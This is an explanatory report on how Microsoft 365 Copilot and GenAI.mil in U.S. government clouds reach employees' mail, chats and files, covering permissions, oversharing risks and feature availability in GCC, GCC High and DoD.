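# Generative AI assistants in U.S. government cloud tenants and their access to mail, chats and files

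## What are government cloud tenants, and which AI assistants run in them?

A government cloud tenant is one public body's separate space, with its own accounts, data and settings, in a cloud service that the provider reserves for government customers. Many U.S. agencies keep their email, chat messages and documents in tenants of Microsoft 365, the suite that includes Outlook, Teams, Word and SharePoint. Microsoft now also sells these agencies Microsoft 365 Copilot, a generative AI assistant inside the suite. Copilot runs on a large language model, answers questions, drafts text, and can search the user's mail, chats and files for material. The Department of Defense has also opened GenAI.mil, a web portal where staff use large language models outside the office suite.

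The cloud an assistant runs in partly determines how much government correspondence it can reach. The choice of product and the permissions that agencies and their employees have already set on mailboxes and shared files matter more.

### How Microsoft came to run three government clouds

*History of Microsoft Cloud Offerings leading to the US Sovereign Cloud*, by Microsoft security architect Wakeman (2021), defines a tenant as a security boundary around a single customer. A directory of the customer's accounts marks this boundary, and the service checks every sign-in against it. In the commercial service, which dates from about 2010, each customer had its own tenant, but the directory service, network and support staff behind all the tenants were global. Support staff in India, for example, could have limited access to provide round-the-clock support.

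Government customers wanted more than that, so Microsoft first gave them the Government Community Cloud (GCC), which Wakeman describes as an enclave of the commercial cloud. Microsoft stores GCC customers' content in the United States, separates it logically from commercial customers' content (by software, not necessarily by separate machines), and lets only screened staff open it. GCC still shares the commercial cloud's directory service and network.

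The two stricter clouds came later and run on Azure Government, a physically isolated version of Microsoft's computing platform. Microsoft built the first, named DoD, for the Department of Defense. The department's rules kept everyone else out, including its own contractors and cabinet-level agencies such as Homeland Security, and according to Wakeman there was "tremendous demand" from both. So Microsoft made a near copy and sold it to them as GCC High. "High" refers to the impact level of the data, not to the defence industry's "high side", which means classified systems. GCC High is for unclassified information only.

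The agency alone does not always identify which cloud a mailbox is in. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the Justice Department had adopted GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it across the department. But the department's Antitrust Division had used plain GCC for investigations and litigation, according to a 2022 report cited in an earlier ProPublica article.

### CUI, FedRAMP and Impact Level 5

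Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. The official registry has more than 20 groups of categories, according to Microsoft's *DoD IL5 overview*. Much CUI is mundane. The Environmental Protection Agency's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), which describes the agency's own Microsoft 365 tenant, carries a CUI marking on every page. EPA runs that tenant in GCC and equips it with tools for marking CUI, so CUI is not confined to the stricter clouds.

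FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the government's common security review for cloud services, designed so that one review can serve many agencies. Its Moderate level is for data whose loss would have a serious adverse effect on an agency, and its High level is for data whose loss would have a severe or catastrophic effect. According to Microsoft's *Office 365 GCC*, GCC is accredited at the High level, but Wakeman and the company's guidance on choosing a cloud put it at Moderate. An agency that depends on the level would do better to check the government's own listing.

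FedRAMP can authorise a service without its reviewers having found it safe. It authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, after its reviewers had reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". ProPublica, which saw a summary of their findings, reported that FedRAMP went ahead largely because agencies were already using the product. Microsoft told the reporters it had supplied comprehensive documentation throughout. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, said the programme's job is to ensure that agencies have enough information to judge the risk themselves.

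Impact Level 5 (IL5) is a grade in the Defense Department's own scheme, which builds on FedRAMP. The current rulebook from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), ranks cloud uses by the sensitivity of the information and the harm its loss could do. IL5 covers CUI that needs more protection than Level 4 gives, and unclassified national security systems. Classified data up to Secret goes to Level 6, according to DISA's *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. At IL5, the provider must keep federal customers physically separate from all others and limit potential access among its own employees to U.S. citizens. DISA approves a particular service, not a company, and the official responsible for each Defense Department use of that service must still accept the risk to the data.

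With those terms in hand, the advice that Microsoft gives customers on choosing a cloud comes down to the following.

| Cloud | Typical customers | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | Federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, their contractors | Government data that must stay in the United States, but no defence-contract CUI or arms-export data |
| GCC High | Defence contractors and federal agencies with stricter needs | CUI, including CUI under defence contracts, and export-controlled data |
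| DoD | The Department of Defense and its mission partners | Defense Department data up to IL5 |

### Where data sits and who may see it

Microsoft distinguishes data residency, which is where a provider stores and processes a customer's data, from data sovereignty, which is the legal, operational and personnel controls over access to it. According to Wakeman, GCC offers residency, and only GCC High and DoD add sovereignty.

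In July 2025, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for years used engineers in China to help maintain its Government Community Cloud (GCC), with U.S.-based "digital escorts" supervising them. The engineers could do this work while the data stayed in American data centres. Microsoft confirmed that it had used escorts in GCC and indicated that it would end the China-based support, as it had just promised to do for the Defense Department's systems.

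The stricter clouds had the same problem, so they don't fit neatly on a scale from residency to sovereignty. In *Office 365 GCC High and DoD*, Microsoft promises that its staff have no standing access to those two clouds, and that anyone who requests temporary access to customer content must first pass citizenship, criminal-record and fingerprint checks. Yet ProPublica found that China-based engineers had serviced Defense Department systems for nearly a decade, and that they had also serviced GCC High. Microsoft has since stopped the practice. In September 2025 the Defense Department barred China-based personnel from its cloud systems. It also required technically qualified escorts and detailed logs wherever other foreign engineers do the work, ProPublica reported.

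All of these rules and failures concern outsiders, namely the provider's engineers, its other customers and foreign governments. They do not affect whether an employee can open a colleague's message.

### Copilot Chat, licensed Copilot and GenAI.mil

Microsoft runs Copilot within the customer's own tenant, and prompts, responses and generated text stay in the government cloud. The data the assistant can use there depends on which of two similarly named products the employee has.

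Copilot Chat comes with eligible Microsoft 365 plans at no extra charge. In its general documentation Microsoft describes it as a chat tool that answers from the language model and the public web, without access of its own to the organisation's files, email or chats. Work material can still get in by three routes:

- The user pastes text into the prompt or attaches a file.
- The user opens the chat inside Outlook, Word or certain other applications, where it can use whatever message or document is open at the time.
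- The user calls on an agent, meaning an assistant configured for a particular task, which has access to organisational data and for which the agency pays by use.

Microsoft turns off web search by default in GCC and GCC High, so the tool can initially draw only on the model's training and whatever comes in by these routes. WaTech, Washington State's technology agency, tells state employees that Copilot Chat does not access their emails, calendar or internal files and uses only what they enter.

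The licensed product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, costs extra and removes that restriction. In a comparison table, Microsoft lists access to work data as "Limited (uploaded files)" without the licence and "Full (meetings, emails, chats, files, and more)" with it. Microsoft makes the same distinction in its announcement for GCC High, where eligible plans include the use of uploaded files but "full work data reasoning" requires the licence.

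Official descriptions often blur the two names, which can mislead readers. A Microsoft training page for government customers says Copilot Chat gives responses based on "emails, documents, meetings, and more", but according to Microsoft's technical documentation, this is true only if the user also holds a licence. HHS's *PTA / PIA* (2025), a privacy assessment of the Department of Health and Human Services' Office 365 system, is similarly unclear. It names the department's new tool as "Microsoft Copilot, Copilot Chat" and gives its purpose as extracting data from documents that the user supplies, which fits the free product. But it also says the tool can interact with personal and health information that users have created in the system, which fits the licensed product better. An agency's announcement that its staff have "Copilot" does not by itself establish that anything is searching their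 mail, because that depends on which licence they hold.

GenAI.mil is separate from the office suite. The War Department (2025), as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, launched the portal in December 2025 for its civilian staff, contractors and military personnel, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model. According to the department, every tool on the portal is certified for CUI and IL5. The department also mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and gives them to the model with the user's question, but it announced no link to anyone's mailbox. Microsoft's DoD cloud also operates at IL5, so an employee can use the level to judge how sensitive the material in a system is allowed to be, but not whether the assistant there can search email.

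### Which colleague can open the message

Access within a tenant depends on permissions. According to HHS, people whom the sender left off an email cannot open it, except for administrators with special rights, who may do so for purposes such as legal discovery or detecting a breach. EPA makes each site's owner responsible for controlling access to uploaded files. Microsoft likewise makes customers responsible for configuring Microsoft 365 and Copilot to meet their legal obligations.

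Copilot relies on users' existing permissions. Narloch (2024) announced the product for GCC in *Microsoft 365 Copilot GCC generally available starting December 13th*, writing that it would draw on the SharePoint, OneDrive, Outlook and Teams data that "an individual has access to".

A government cloud keeps data inside a boundary, but it does not determine which colleagues, or which colleagues' assistants, can open a given message. Suppose a personnel specialist emails a supervisor about an employee's medical leave and attaches a doctor's letter. If both hold Copilot licences, each one's assistant can use the message because each of them can open it. If the supervisor then saves the letter to a SharePoint site that an old setting leaves open to the whole office, every licensed colleague's assistant may find it in answer to a loosely worded question. This can happen without the letter leaving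 the tenant or the country, and without any foreign engineer having access to it. The result would be the same if the agency moved to GCC High and copied its permissions across.

This matters more because official mail holds more than official business in the narrow sense. EPA's assessment lists the types of data in its tenant, across email, SharePoint, OneDrive and other services. They include pay grade, bargaining unit, disability status, requests for workplace accommodation, medical documentation, exceptions from Covid vaccination (some on religious grounds), Social Security numbers and bank account numbers. EPA's labels for these entries are hard to rely on. Its table classes disability status as ordinary personal information rather than sensitive or health information, and does not count an accommodation request as personal information at all.

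The material at HHS is broader still because the department's work involves the public. HHS writes that the personal information in its system may be used in decisions on benefits, health care payment or treatment, background checks and disciplinary actions, among dozens of other activities. People write all of it into messages rather than entering it in forms or fixed fields, and the department considers reviewing the personal information in email, Teams and Copilot "would not be efficient or appropriate". An agency that doesn't do this review has no inventory of its mail to help it decide what an assistant should be able to find.

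Retention rules affect how much old mail an assistant can reach. EPA keeps ordinary users' email for 10 years, and keeps the email of certain senior officials and of people under a legal hold indefinitely or until the hold ends. HHS has no retention policy for its Office 365 system, and users there can archive messages for as long as they like. A Copilot Chat user who attaches one letter exposes only that letter to the model, but when a user with the full licence asks a question in a tenant like these, the assistant may draw on years of correspondence, much of it about other people.

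## How does Copilot get access to a user's mail, chats and files?

When an employee with a full licence asks Microsoft 365 Copilot a question, the software searches the employee's work data and passes the question and the results to a large language model. Microsoft calls this grounding. Microsoft does not train the model on prompts or on the data that Copilot retrieves, so the model has not memorised the agency's mail. If an answer contains something private about a colleague, the search most likely found it, so it matters where the search looks and whose permissions it uses.

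### One request, from prompt to record

Suppose a contracting officer asks Copilot what a vendor told her office about a delivery date.

1. She types the question in the Copilot app, or in an application such as Outlook or Word. She has signed in as usual, and Microsoft applies the tenant's ordinary rules on multifactor authentication and approved devices to Copilot too.
2. Copilot looks for relevant items through Microsoft Graph, the interface through which software reads mail, calendars, chats and files, and in a catalogue called the semantic index.
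3. The search leaves out anything that the officer has no permission to open.
4. Copilot adds text from the items it found to her question and sends the enlarged prompt to the language model, which writes a reply.
5. Copilot processes the reply. According to a Microsoft training module, this can include more calls to Graph, as well as security, compliance and privacy checks.
6. The officer receives the answer, with citations to its sources, and Microsoft 365 stores a record of the exchange.

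The search software checks the officer's permissions during the search, so the model receives only material that she could have opened herself. Her prompts can't make it disclose her director's mail, because it never receives that mail. This protection depends on the search software applying the permissions correctly.

A licensed user can also turn off Copilot's search of work data. Microsoft now calls the layer that connects Copilot to this data "Work IQ", and the Copilot app has a button for it that is on by default. When the button is off, Copilot answers from attachments, the public web and the user's profile and preferences.

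If an agency allows web search, Copilot may also send a short query to Bing. In an example on an older Microsoft privacy page, a user asks for a report on a company, Fabrikam, because of a possible acquisition. Copilot sends only "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials", so Bing gets the company's name but doesn't learn of the possible acquisition. Microsoft also says that both the prompt and work data can shape these queries.

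The semantic index improves on ordinary keyword search. Microsoft builds it by turning text into vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. In Microsoft's example, a user looking for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor's design work doesn't have to remember the colleague's wording, because the search also tries words such as "elated" and "amazed". Graph ranks the results partly by its records about the user and her close colleagues.

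The semantic index has a tenant level, built from text-based SharePoint files, and a user level, which covers each user's mailbox and documents. Microsoft indexes new SharePoint documents daily if at least two people can access the site. Administrators can't turn the index off. They can exclude a SharePoint site from it, but this also removes the site from ordinary search.

Each exchange with Copilot leaves a record of the prompt, the response and the citations. According to SharePoint Europe's *Mastering Data Management for Microsoft 365 Copilot*, prompts and responses are stored in a hidden part of the user's mailbox for compliance purposes. Microsoft says users can delete their chat history, but the agency's retention policies determine what remains available to investigators. Copilot therefore adds to the correspondence it searches. If a supervisor asks it about an employee's medical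 leave, the tenant will hold another document about that leave.

### The view-permission rule

In Microsoft's words, Copilot "only surfaces organizational data to which individual users have at least view permissions". Two more conditions apply in practice, since Copilot must support the kind of item and no policy may exclude it. For a given user, the rule comes to this:

usable items = (items the user may view ∩ items Copilot supports) − items excluded by policy

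The symbol ∩ means that an item must be in both sets. Copilot can't use a channel post that the user can't open, or a file in an unsupported format, even if the user owns the file. The last term covers items such as a site that administrators have removed from search or a message that a data loss prevention (DLP) policy keeps from Copilot. If a file is encrypted, Microsoft generally requires the user to have a separate right to extract its content, in addition to permission to view it.

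People can get permission to view something without noticing. Microsoft counts files they created or received directly, as well as files shared with their teams or groups. An employee who joins a project team for a month may gain access to its shared folder, and will probably keep that access until somebody removes her from the team.

The rule also applies regardless of the user's purpose. A personnel specialist who can open leave requests to process them can also ask Copilot about them out of curiosity. Agency policy may forbid this, but the view-permission check won't prevent it.

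### Which mailboxes, chats and files Copilot covers

"Items Copilot supports" is the hardest part of the formula to fill in because Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent. The closest thing to an official list is the table of supported content on Microsoft's semantic index page, but other pages include sources missing from the table and contradict it on shared mailboxes.

| Source | In the semantic-index table | Elsewhere |
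|---|---|---|
| Primary mailbox | Supported | Covered |
| Archive mailbox | Not supported | Covered, according to one practitioner site |
| Shared and delegated mailboxes | Not supported | Covered in the Copilot app and newer versions of Outlook |
| Calendar | No entry | Covered |
| Teams chats | No entry | Covered |
| Teams channels | No entry | Probably covered, but seldom named separately |
| Meeting transcripts | No entry | Covered, according to an industry analyst |
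| OneDrive files | Listed by file type | Covered |
| SharePoint files | Listed by file type | Covered if the site is searchable |

A shared mailbox is an address that several people read, such as a personnel help desk. A delegated mailbox belongs to one person who has let someone else, often an assistant, work in it. In December 2023, MichelvanVliet (2023), a contributor to Microsoft's user forum, wrote that Copilot in Outlook worked only with the user's primary mailbox, which ruled out both kinds. Microsoft opened both to Copilot's chat tool in September 2025, according to two entries on its product roadmap, *Shared mailbox access for emails in Copilot Chat* (2025) and *Scope delegated mailbox access for emails in Business Chat* (2024). Both entries list only the worldwide commercial cloud, so government users can't assume that they got the feature at the same time.

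The Copilot app and Outlook handle shared and delegate mailboxes differently. In the app, the user has to name the mailbox in the prompt. To use Copilot with someone else's mail, she needs full delegate access, not just permission to see a few folders, according to Microsoft's *Use Copilot in shared mailboxes and delegate mailboxes*. In Outlook, the user opens the other mailbox and asks questions as if it were her own. If she has permission for only some folders, Microsoft limits Copilot to those. Copilot can summarise mail and draft replies there, but it can't yet send or delete messages or schedule meetings.

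Microsoft planned to roll out the Outlook version between April and June 2026. Its notice to administrators, *Copilot Chat available in shared and delegate mailboxes* (2026), lists executive assistants, support desks, and HR and finance teams as beneficiaries. Their shared mail also tends to be about other people. Administrators didn't have to do anything to enable the feature, though Microsoft recommended that they review mailbox permissions. Microsoft later added that classic Outlook for Windows did not yet have it. An earlier notice, reposted by D365Hub, advised administrators to make sure users understood that anyone with access to a shared mailbox could analyse its contents with Copilot.

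It is unclear why the semantic-index table still excludes these mailboxes. The entries may be out of date. Another copy of the Microsoft page introduces the table in different words but has the same mailbox entries, so Microsoft may have revised the text without revising the table. Alternatively, Copilot may reach shared mail through ordinary search, without semantic matching. Either way, the table isn't reliable evidence that Copilot can't reach an agency's shared mailboxes.

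It is less clear whether Copilot can reach the archive mailbox, a second store for a person's older messages. Where an agency has enabled one, the default policy moves mail there after two years, according to Microsoft. The semantic-index table excludes archive mailboxes, but Office 365 for IT Pros' *Can Microsoft 365 Copilot Access Archive Mailboxes?* says Copilot can find archived items because Microsoft Search indexes them. Microsoft's training material confirms the indexing but doesn't mention Copilot. The article is probably right, at least for keyword searches.

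At an agency like EPA, which keeps ordinary users' mail for ten years, Copilot might reach all of that mail or only two years of it. An administrator could check which by asking Copilot about a known message from several years ago.

Microsoft lists calendars among the sources for Copilot's answers. In Outlook, this includes calendars that the user manages for someone else. If the user asks about "my meetings today" from a delegated mailbox, Copilot returns the other person's meetings.

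Microsoft lists "chats" as a source without distinguishing private conversations between two people from posts in a Teams channel, which every channel member can read. Sanfilippo's *Copilot for Microsoft 365 Architecture* uses the broader phrase "Teams conversations". Microsoft applies the view-permission rule to Teams as a whole, so it is safest to assume that a channel member's Copilot can use the channel's posts.

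Sanfilippo also includes meeting transcripts, which turn what people said aloud into searchable text. Microsoft usually just lists "meetings". It advertises Copilot as a way to catch up on meetings the user missed, so the user needn't have attended, but the advertisement doesn't make clear whether an invitation is enough. Teams is also creating a new kind of file about meetings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Revamps Purview Retention Policies for Copilot* describes AI-generated meeting archives that employees aren't meant to read directly, but that Copilot uses to answer participants' questions about what happened.

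OneDrive holds an employee's own files and those that others have shared from theirs. Microsoft applies the user's existing permissions to these files but excludes documents that still use an older form of rights protection. The same rule applies to SharePoint, which holds the files of teams and whole offices, as long as the site remains searchable. For both, the semantic-index table lists Word, PowerPoint, PDF, OneNote and web page files. The table does not list Excel files, even though agencies keep many of their lists of people in spreadsheets.

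That gap offers less protection than it seems to, because a spreadsheet may turn up through ordinary search even if it isn't in the semantic index. Practical 365's *Gently Rotting Documents Can Corrupt Copilot Output* counts worksheets among the forgotten files that employees leave in SharePoint and OneDrive, and warns that Microsoft Search indexes old material along with new. Copilot may then use the old material in an answer. Microsoft (2025) also announced that Copilot would draw on additional file types.

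### Delegated and application permissions

Copilot searches as the signed-in user, but other software in the same tenant may not. Microsoft Graph has two kinds of permission. With a delegated permission, software acts for a signed-in user and can reach only what that user can. With an application permission, it acts under its own identity, with nobody signed in, and can reach all the data the permission covers.

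The same permission name can refer to either a delegated or an application permission. In Microsoft's example, an application that holds the delegated form of Files.Read.All on behalf of an employee named Tom can read only the files Tom can already open, despite the "All" in the name. If it holds the application form, it can read every file in the organisation.

Mail.Read, the permission to read email, can likewise cover one person's mail or everyone's in a tenant, depending on whether it is granted as a delegated or an application permission. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* gives the example of an application that shows a user her recent messages. It asks her to consent to Mail.Read and then reads mail on her behalf. Netskope, a security company, asks its customers for Mail.Read as an application permission, which it describes as "Read mail in all mailboxes". Netskope requests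 it through the interface to Exchange, Microsoft's mail service, but the same distinction applies in Graph.

Users can often consent to delegated access to their own data, unless the agency's policy forbids it, but only two senior types of administrator can approve an application permission. These administrators can also narrow the permission. For example, PoliteMail, an email software vendor, tells customers how to use an access policy to restrict its product to a particular mailbox. An application permission for mail may therefore reach every mailbox, and an auditor would have to check the access policy to find out.

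Because of these differences, agencies can fairly say that Copilot is designed to access only what its user can access, but the same claim may be false of another company's assistant, or of an agent that sorts a department's mail overnight with no one signed in. For some connectors, which bring data from other systems into Microsoft 365, Microsoft uses a background program that requires application permissions, but Copilot still checks the individual user's access before it returns the imported data.

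Application permissions can also expose the questions people ask Copilot. One Microsoft Graph permission, AiEnterpriseInteraction.Read.All, lets approved software read all of an organisation's AI interactions. It has no delegated form. An agency might grant it to a compliance tool, which could then read every employee's questions to Copilot, including those about colleagues.

### A worked example

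The people and numbers here are invented. Maria Ortiz is a programme officer with a full Copilot licence. She needs someone to lead a site visit in March and is considering Daniel Reed, who works down the hall.

| Where Ortiz has access | What it holds | Items that mention Reed | Why she can open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own mailbox | 12,000 messages | 180 | She sent or received them |
| Shared mailbox for leave and travel | 40,000 messages | 65 | Her whole team covers it |
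| Three Teams channels | 6,000 posts | 40 | She is a member |
| SharePoint site | 1 personnel spreadsheet | 1 row | The site is open to the whole organisation |

Ortiz has permission to open 58,001 items, and 286 of them mention Reed. She has read only some of these and doesn't know that the spreadsheet exists.

In the Copilot app, Ortiz asks, "Is Daniel Reed available to lead the site visit in March?" Copilot could reply that Reed is having medical treatment until April, that he is often away on Thursdays, and that he has asked for a reduced schedule. The information about his treatment comes from an email chain that a colleague forwarded to Ortiz last autumn. She read the travel dates at the top and never scrolled down to Reed's explanation to his supervisor. A post in one of the Teams channels mentions his Thursday absences. His request for a reduced schedule is in the spreadsheet, in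 a column for workplace accommodations, next to his pay grade and performance rating.

Ortiz then opens the shared mailbox in Outlook and asks again. Copilot searches that mailbox and could find Reed's original leave request, in which he named his condition. In the app, she would have had to name the shared mailbox in her prompt.

Ortiz had permission to view every item, and no policy excluded any of them. Someone had sent her the email chain, her manager had given the team access to the shared mailbox, she belonged to the channel, and the personnel office had left its site open to everyone. The spreadsheet is the only item that Copilot might not support, and that doubt would disappear if the personnel office had saved a copy as a PDF.

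How the spreadsheet was shared also affects whether Copilot finds it. Suppose the personnel office had kept the site closed and emailed round a link that worked for everyone in the organisation. According to Microsoft, such a link doesn't add a file to the tenant-level index, and the file enters a person's own index only after she has used the link. Ortiz could have opened the spreadsheet just as easily, but her Copilot would have been much less likely to find it.

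Administrators could have kept the spreadsheet out by limiting the site to people who needed it. They could also have removed the site from search, which Microsoft suggests only for sensitive material such as payroll, HR or financial information. Neither step would have affected the forwarded email.

### Does Copilot give anyone new access?

Microsoft usually says that Copilot shows people only what they could already see. A commenter on Microsoft Tech Community argued on the same grounds that prompts that turn up negative material about a person pose no privacy problem, because Copilot would reveal nothing new to a user who already had access.

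The claim is right about permissions. Copilot doesn't open closed sites, and if Ortiz could never have read a message, a properly working Copilot won't show it to her. But the commenter's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can have access to a document without knowing what is in it. Ortiz had access to 40,000 messages in the shared mailbox, and nobody would assume she had read them all.

Before Copilot, she would have had to suspect that the spreadsheet existed, find it and look up Reed's row. She would also have needed a reason to look, and a curious colleague might hesitate before searching a personnel site. With Copilot, she only had to ask an innocent question about a site visit. Copilot also combined three sources, and its answer revealed more than any one of them did.

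Microsoft Search removed some of this friction before Copilot existed. It covered many of the same files, and an employee who typed Reed's name into it might have found the spreadsheet. Copilot can also match on meaning and write up what it finds, so the user no longer has to choose the right words or open each result. But it can miss documents, so a document's absence from an answer doesn't show that the user lacks access to it.

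Oversharing, meaning that files, sites or mailboxes are open to more people than need them, existed long before Copilot, but it often did little harm because hardly anyone came across the exposed material. To prepare for Copilot, Microsoft tells administrators to find overshared sites, make sure every site has an owner, and clean up sites that nobody uses. Office 365 for IT Pros calls restricted access the most important step in a Copilot deployment. It recommends keeping Copilot away from stored information until the tenant is ready, and describes the lack of guardrails at launch as "staggering".

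Most of that advice is about SharePoint, where an agency can restrict access to a site that should never have been open. Mail is harder to fix. A colleague forwarded the message about Reed's treatment to Ortiz, and a review of site permissions won't find it in her mailbox.

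## What can Copilot read and do in GCC, GCC High and DoD?

Microsoft adds Copilot features to GCC, GCC High and DoD at different times, so what Copilot can do for an agency depends on its cloud. By autumn 2026, Copilot could search work data and draft mail for licensed users in all three. In GCC High and DoD, and probably in GCC, agents could also create and change records in other systems. Microsoft had begun to let employees without a Copilot licence ask questions about their whole inbox.

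### Release dates

Microsoft announced licensed Copilot for GCC in mid-December 2024. *New AI capabilities available for Government environments* (Carlson, 2025) announced general availability in DoD on 14 August 2025, so customers there could buy licences from that month. *Microsoft 365 Copilot is now available in GCC-High* (Jones, 2025) announced the GCC High release on 1 December 2025. DoD, the most isolated of the three clouds, therefore had Copilot more than three months before GCC High.

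Carlson's announcement and Microsoft's roadmap entry *Your AI assistant in the DoD environment* (2025), which has the status "Launched", contradict the consultancy Copilot Consulting, which still described Copilot in DoD as a controlled preview in July 2026. The consultancy may have been thinking of missing features. It estimated that GCC had roughly 90% of the commercial service's Copilot features and GCC High 75–80%, with DoD "materially lower". Microsoft attributes such gaps to each cloud's isolation and compliance requirements, and says the more isolated clouds restrict other companies' products more tightly.

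Microsoft (2024) listed Copilot Chat, which needs no Copilot licence, on the roadmap for GCC and had marked it as launched there by July 2025. Microsoft had launched it in DoD by October 2025 and in GCC High by January 2026.

Microsoft's roadmap marks each feature as in development, rolling out or launched. "Launched" means only that Microsoft has released the feature to that cloud. An agency there may have switched it off or never bought the licences. The titles of roadmap entries can also be misleading. *Organizational Data Service is now available in GCC-High* (2026) had the status "In development" when Microsoft published it on 1 September 2026.

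### Features by cloud

The best starting point is Microsoft's service description, which lists Copilot's features for each cloud. A copy from April 2026 conflicts in several places with *Continuing our momentum* (Jones, 2026), a Microsoft blog post dated 2 April 2026. The table below combines these two sources with roadmap entries, most of which are newer. The dates show when Microsoft published or last updated the information, which may be later than the feature's release.

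| Feature | GCC | GCC High | DoD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Outlook | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) |
| Copilot in Teams chats and channels | Yes (Apr 2026) | Unclear; "not yet" (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) |
| Copilot in Teams meetings | Unclear; "not yet" (Apr 2026) | Unclear; "not yet" (Apr 2026) | Unclear; "not yet" (Apr 2026) |
| Copilot Search | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) |
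| Copilot in SharePoint | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) |
| Copilot in OneDrive | Yes (Apr 2026) | No (Apr 2026) | No (Apr 2026) |
| Copilot connectors | Yes (Apr 2026) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) | Launched (13 July 2026) |
| SharePoint agents | Yes (Apr 2026) | No (Apr 2026) | Yes (Apr 2026) |
| Analyst | Yes (2 Apr 2026) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) |
| Researcher | Rolling out (2 Apr 2026) | Planned for first half of 2026 (Dec 2025) | To follow GCC (2 Apr 2026) |
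| Agent Builder | Yes (Aug 2025) | Yes (2 Apr 2026) | Not announced (2 Apr 2026) |
| Agents with actions | Probably (Apr 2026) | Launched (20 July 2026) | Launched (20 July 2026) |
| Agents using the Model Context Protocol | Probably; related feature rolling out (18 Aug 2026) | Probably; related feature rolling out (18 Aug 2026) | Probably; related feature rolling out (18 Aug 2026) |
| Whole-inbox questions without a licence | Rolling out (29 Oct 2026) | Rolling out (29 Oct 2026) | Rolling out (29 Oct 2026) |

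The sharpest conflict is over Copilot Search, which lets users search for emails, chats and documents in ordinary language. The April copy of Microsoft's service description lists it as unavailable in GCC High and DoD, but Jones lists it as available in all three clouds. Jones is probably right, because Microsoft had planned to bring Search to GCC High in the first half of 2026 and had corrected its December announcement a day after publication to make that clear.

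Other parts of the service description also look out of date. According to one footnote, agents are unavailable in every government cloud, but the table lists several kinds of agent as available. The GCC High entry for Outlook points to a footnote about Teams. Microsoft seems to have added new rows and notes without removing the old ones.

A licensed user can ask Copilot questions about her mail without using Copilot Search, which is a separate search page in the Copilot app. Carlson listed Copilot Chat with access to "work data, files, and meetings" among the DoD features in August 2025, eight months before Microsoft announced Search for DoD.

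Similarly, Copilot may still use files in employees' OneDrive folders when the OneDrive row is marked "No". "Copilot in OneDrive" lets users summarise, compare or ask about up to five files from File Explorer or OneDrive's web page without opening them. GCC High users don't have this shortcut, but their licence still lets Copilot draw on work files through the chat.

Microsoft's statements about Copilot in Teams chats in GCC High conflict, and the newer one is less convincing. A roadmap entry last updated in January 2026 lists Teams among the applications where Copilot had launched. A note in the April service description says Copilot in Teams chats and channels was "not yet available" there. Summit 7's *Copilot for GCC High*, a page of answers for defence contractors, still listed it as missing in August 2026, but the page refers readers to the service description and may simply repeat Microsoft's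 older note. DoD users have had Copilot in chats and channels since the 2025 launch, when Microsoft left out only Compose, which helps write messages. Carlson's announcement nonetheless advertised help with drafting messages in Teams.

Microsoft's record on meetings is worse. In a July 2025 copy of the service description, Microsoft still said GCC would get Copilot in Teams meetings in the first quarter of 2025. Carlson then advertised meeting recaps for DoD. By April 2026, Microsoft said in a footnote that the feature had not reached any government cloud. That is the most recent entry, but it appears among the out-of-date footnotes, so an agency would do better to test the feature in its own tenant. Even without the feature, Copilot may use a meeting's invitation, attached files and related messages.

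In Outlook, Copilot picks out messages that look important, summarises them and drafts replies. In the commercial service it can also turn an email into a meeting invitation with one click. In April 2026, Microsoft listed that feature as missing in all three government clouds.

Jones also announced that Copilot can extract text from uploaded images, so users can now use a photograph or scan of a doctor's letter as they would a typed one. Copilot can also run program code to analyse data during a conversation. Both features were available in all three clouds, where Copilot used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 for chat and GPT-5 for reasoning.

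### Copilot Chat and the whole inbox

Until recently, only the licensed product could search an employee's whole mailbox. Microsoft (2025) announced in November 2025 that Copilot Chat in Outlook, in the worldwide commercial service, would go from working with a single email thread to using the user's "entire inbox, calendar, meetings, and other enterprise data". Users without a license could then ask it to find information across their inbox, pick out tasks or help manage their calendar. Microsoft began the rollout in January 2026 and planned to finish by March, with no action required from administrators.

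Government users are starting to get Copilot Chat that can reason over their Outlook inbox too. Microsoft's *Copilot Chat in Outlook expands to reason over inbox* (2026), a roadmap entry covering GCC, GCC High and DoD, changed to "Rolling out" on 29 October 2026. Microsoft first planned the release for August, then moved it to September. The entry applies to Outlook on the web, computers and phones for people without a Microsoft 365 Copilot licence.

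The rollout had only just begun, so by early November some agencies may have had the feature and others not. Microsoft's roadmap entry doesn't say whether government administrators must approve it first. In DoD, at least, Microsoft had already built the side pane where the feature would appear. Microsoft's *Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, OneNote, and Outlook for DoD* (2025) describes this pane, which is for both licensed and unlicensed users and was rolling out in November 2025.

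The change could affect far more people than the licensed product does, because eligible Microsoft 365 plans include Copilot Chat at no extra charge. An agency that bought 500 Copilot licences for a workforce of 20,000 might have assumed that an assistant could search only 500 people's mail. Once the feature arrives, an assistant will also be able to search the mail of any other employee who uses Copilot Chat in Outlook. Advice such as Washington State's, that Copilot Chat doesn't access employees' emails, will be wrong wherever the feature is on.

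The phrase "other enterprise data" leaves some doubt about what the tool can access beyond mail and calendars. Microsoft put tighter limits on the other additions in the same worldwide announcement, which help unlicensed users write documents, spreadsheets and presentations. These use web data and files that the user points to, but have no access to work data. An unlicensed employee may therefore get an answer drawn from years of correspondence when she asks in Outlook, but only from the web and her attached file when she asks in Word.

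### From reading to acting

Copilot has mostly been used to find material and write text, and the user decides whether to send the text to anyone. Agents can also make changes if someone connects them to software that allows it.

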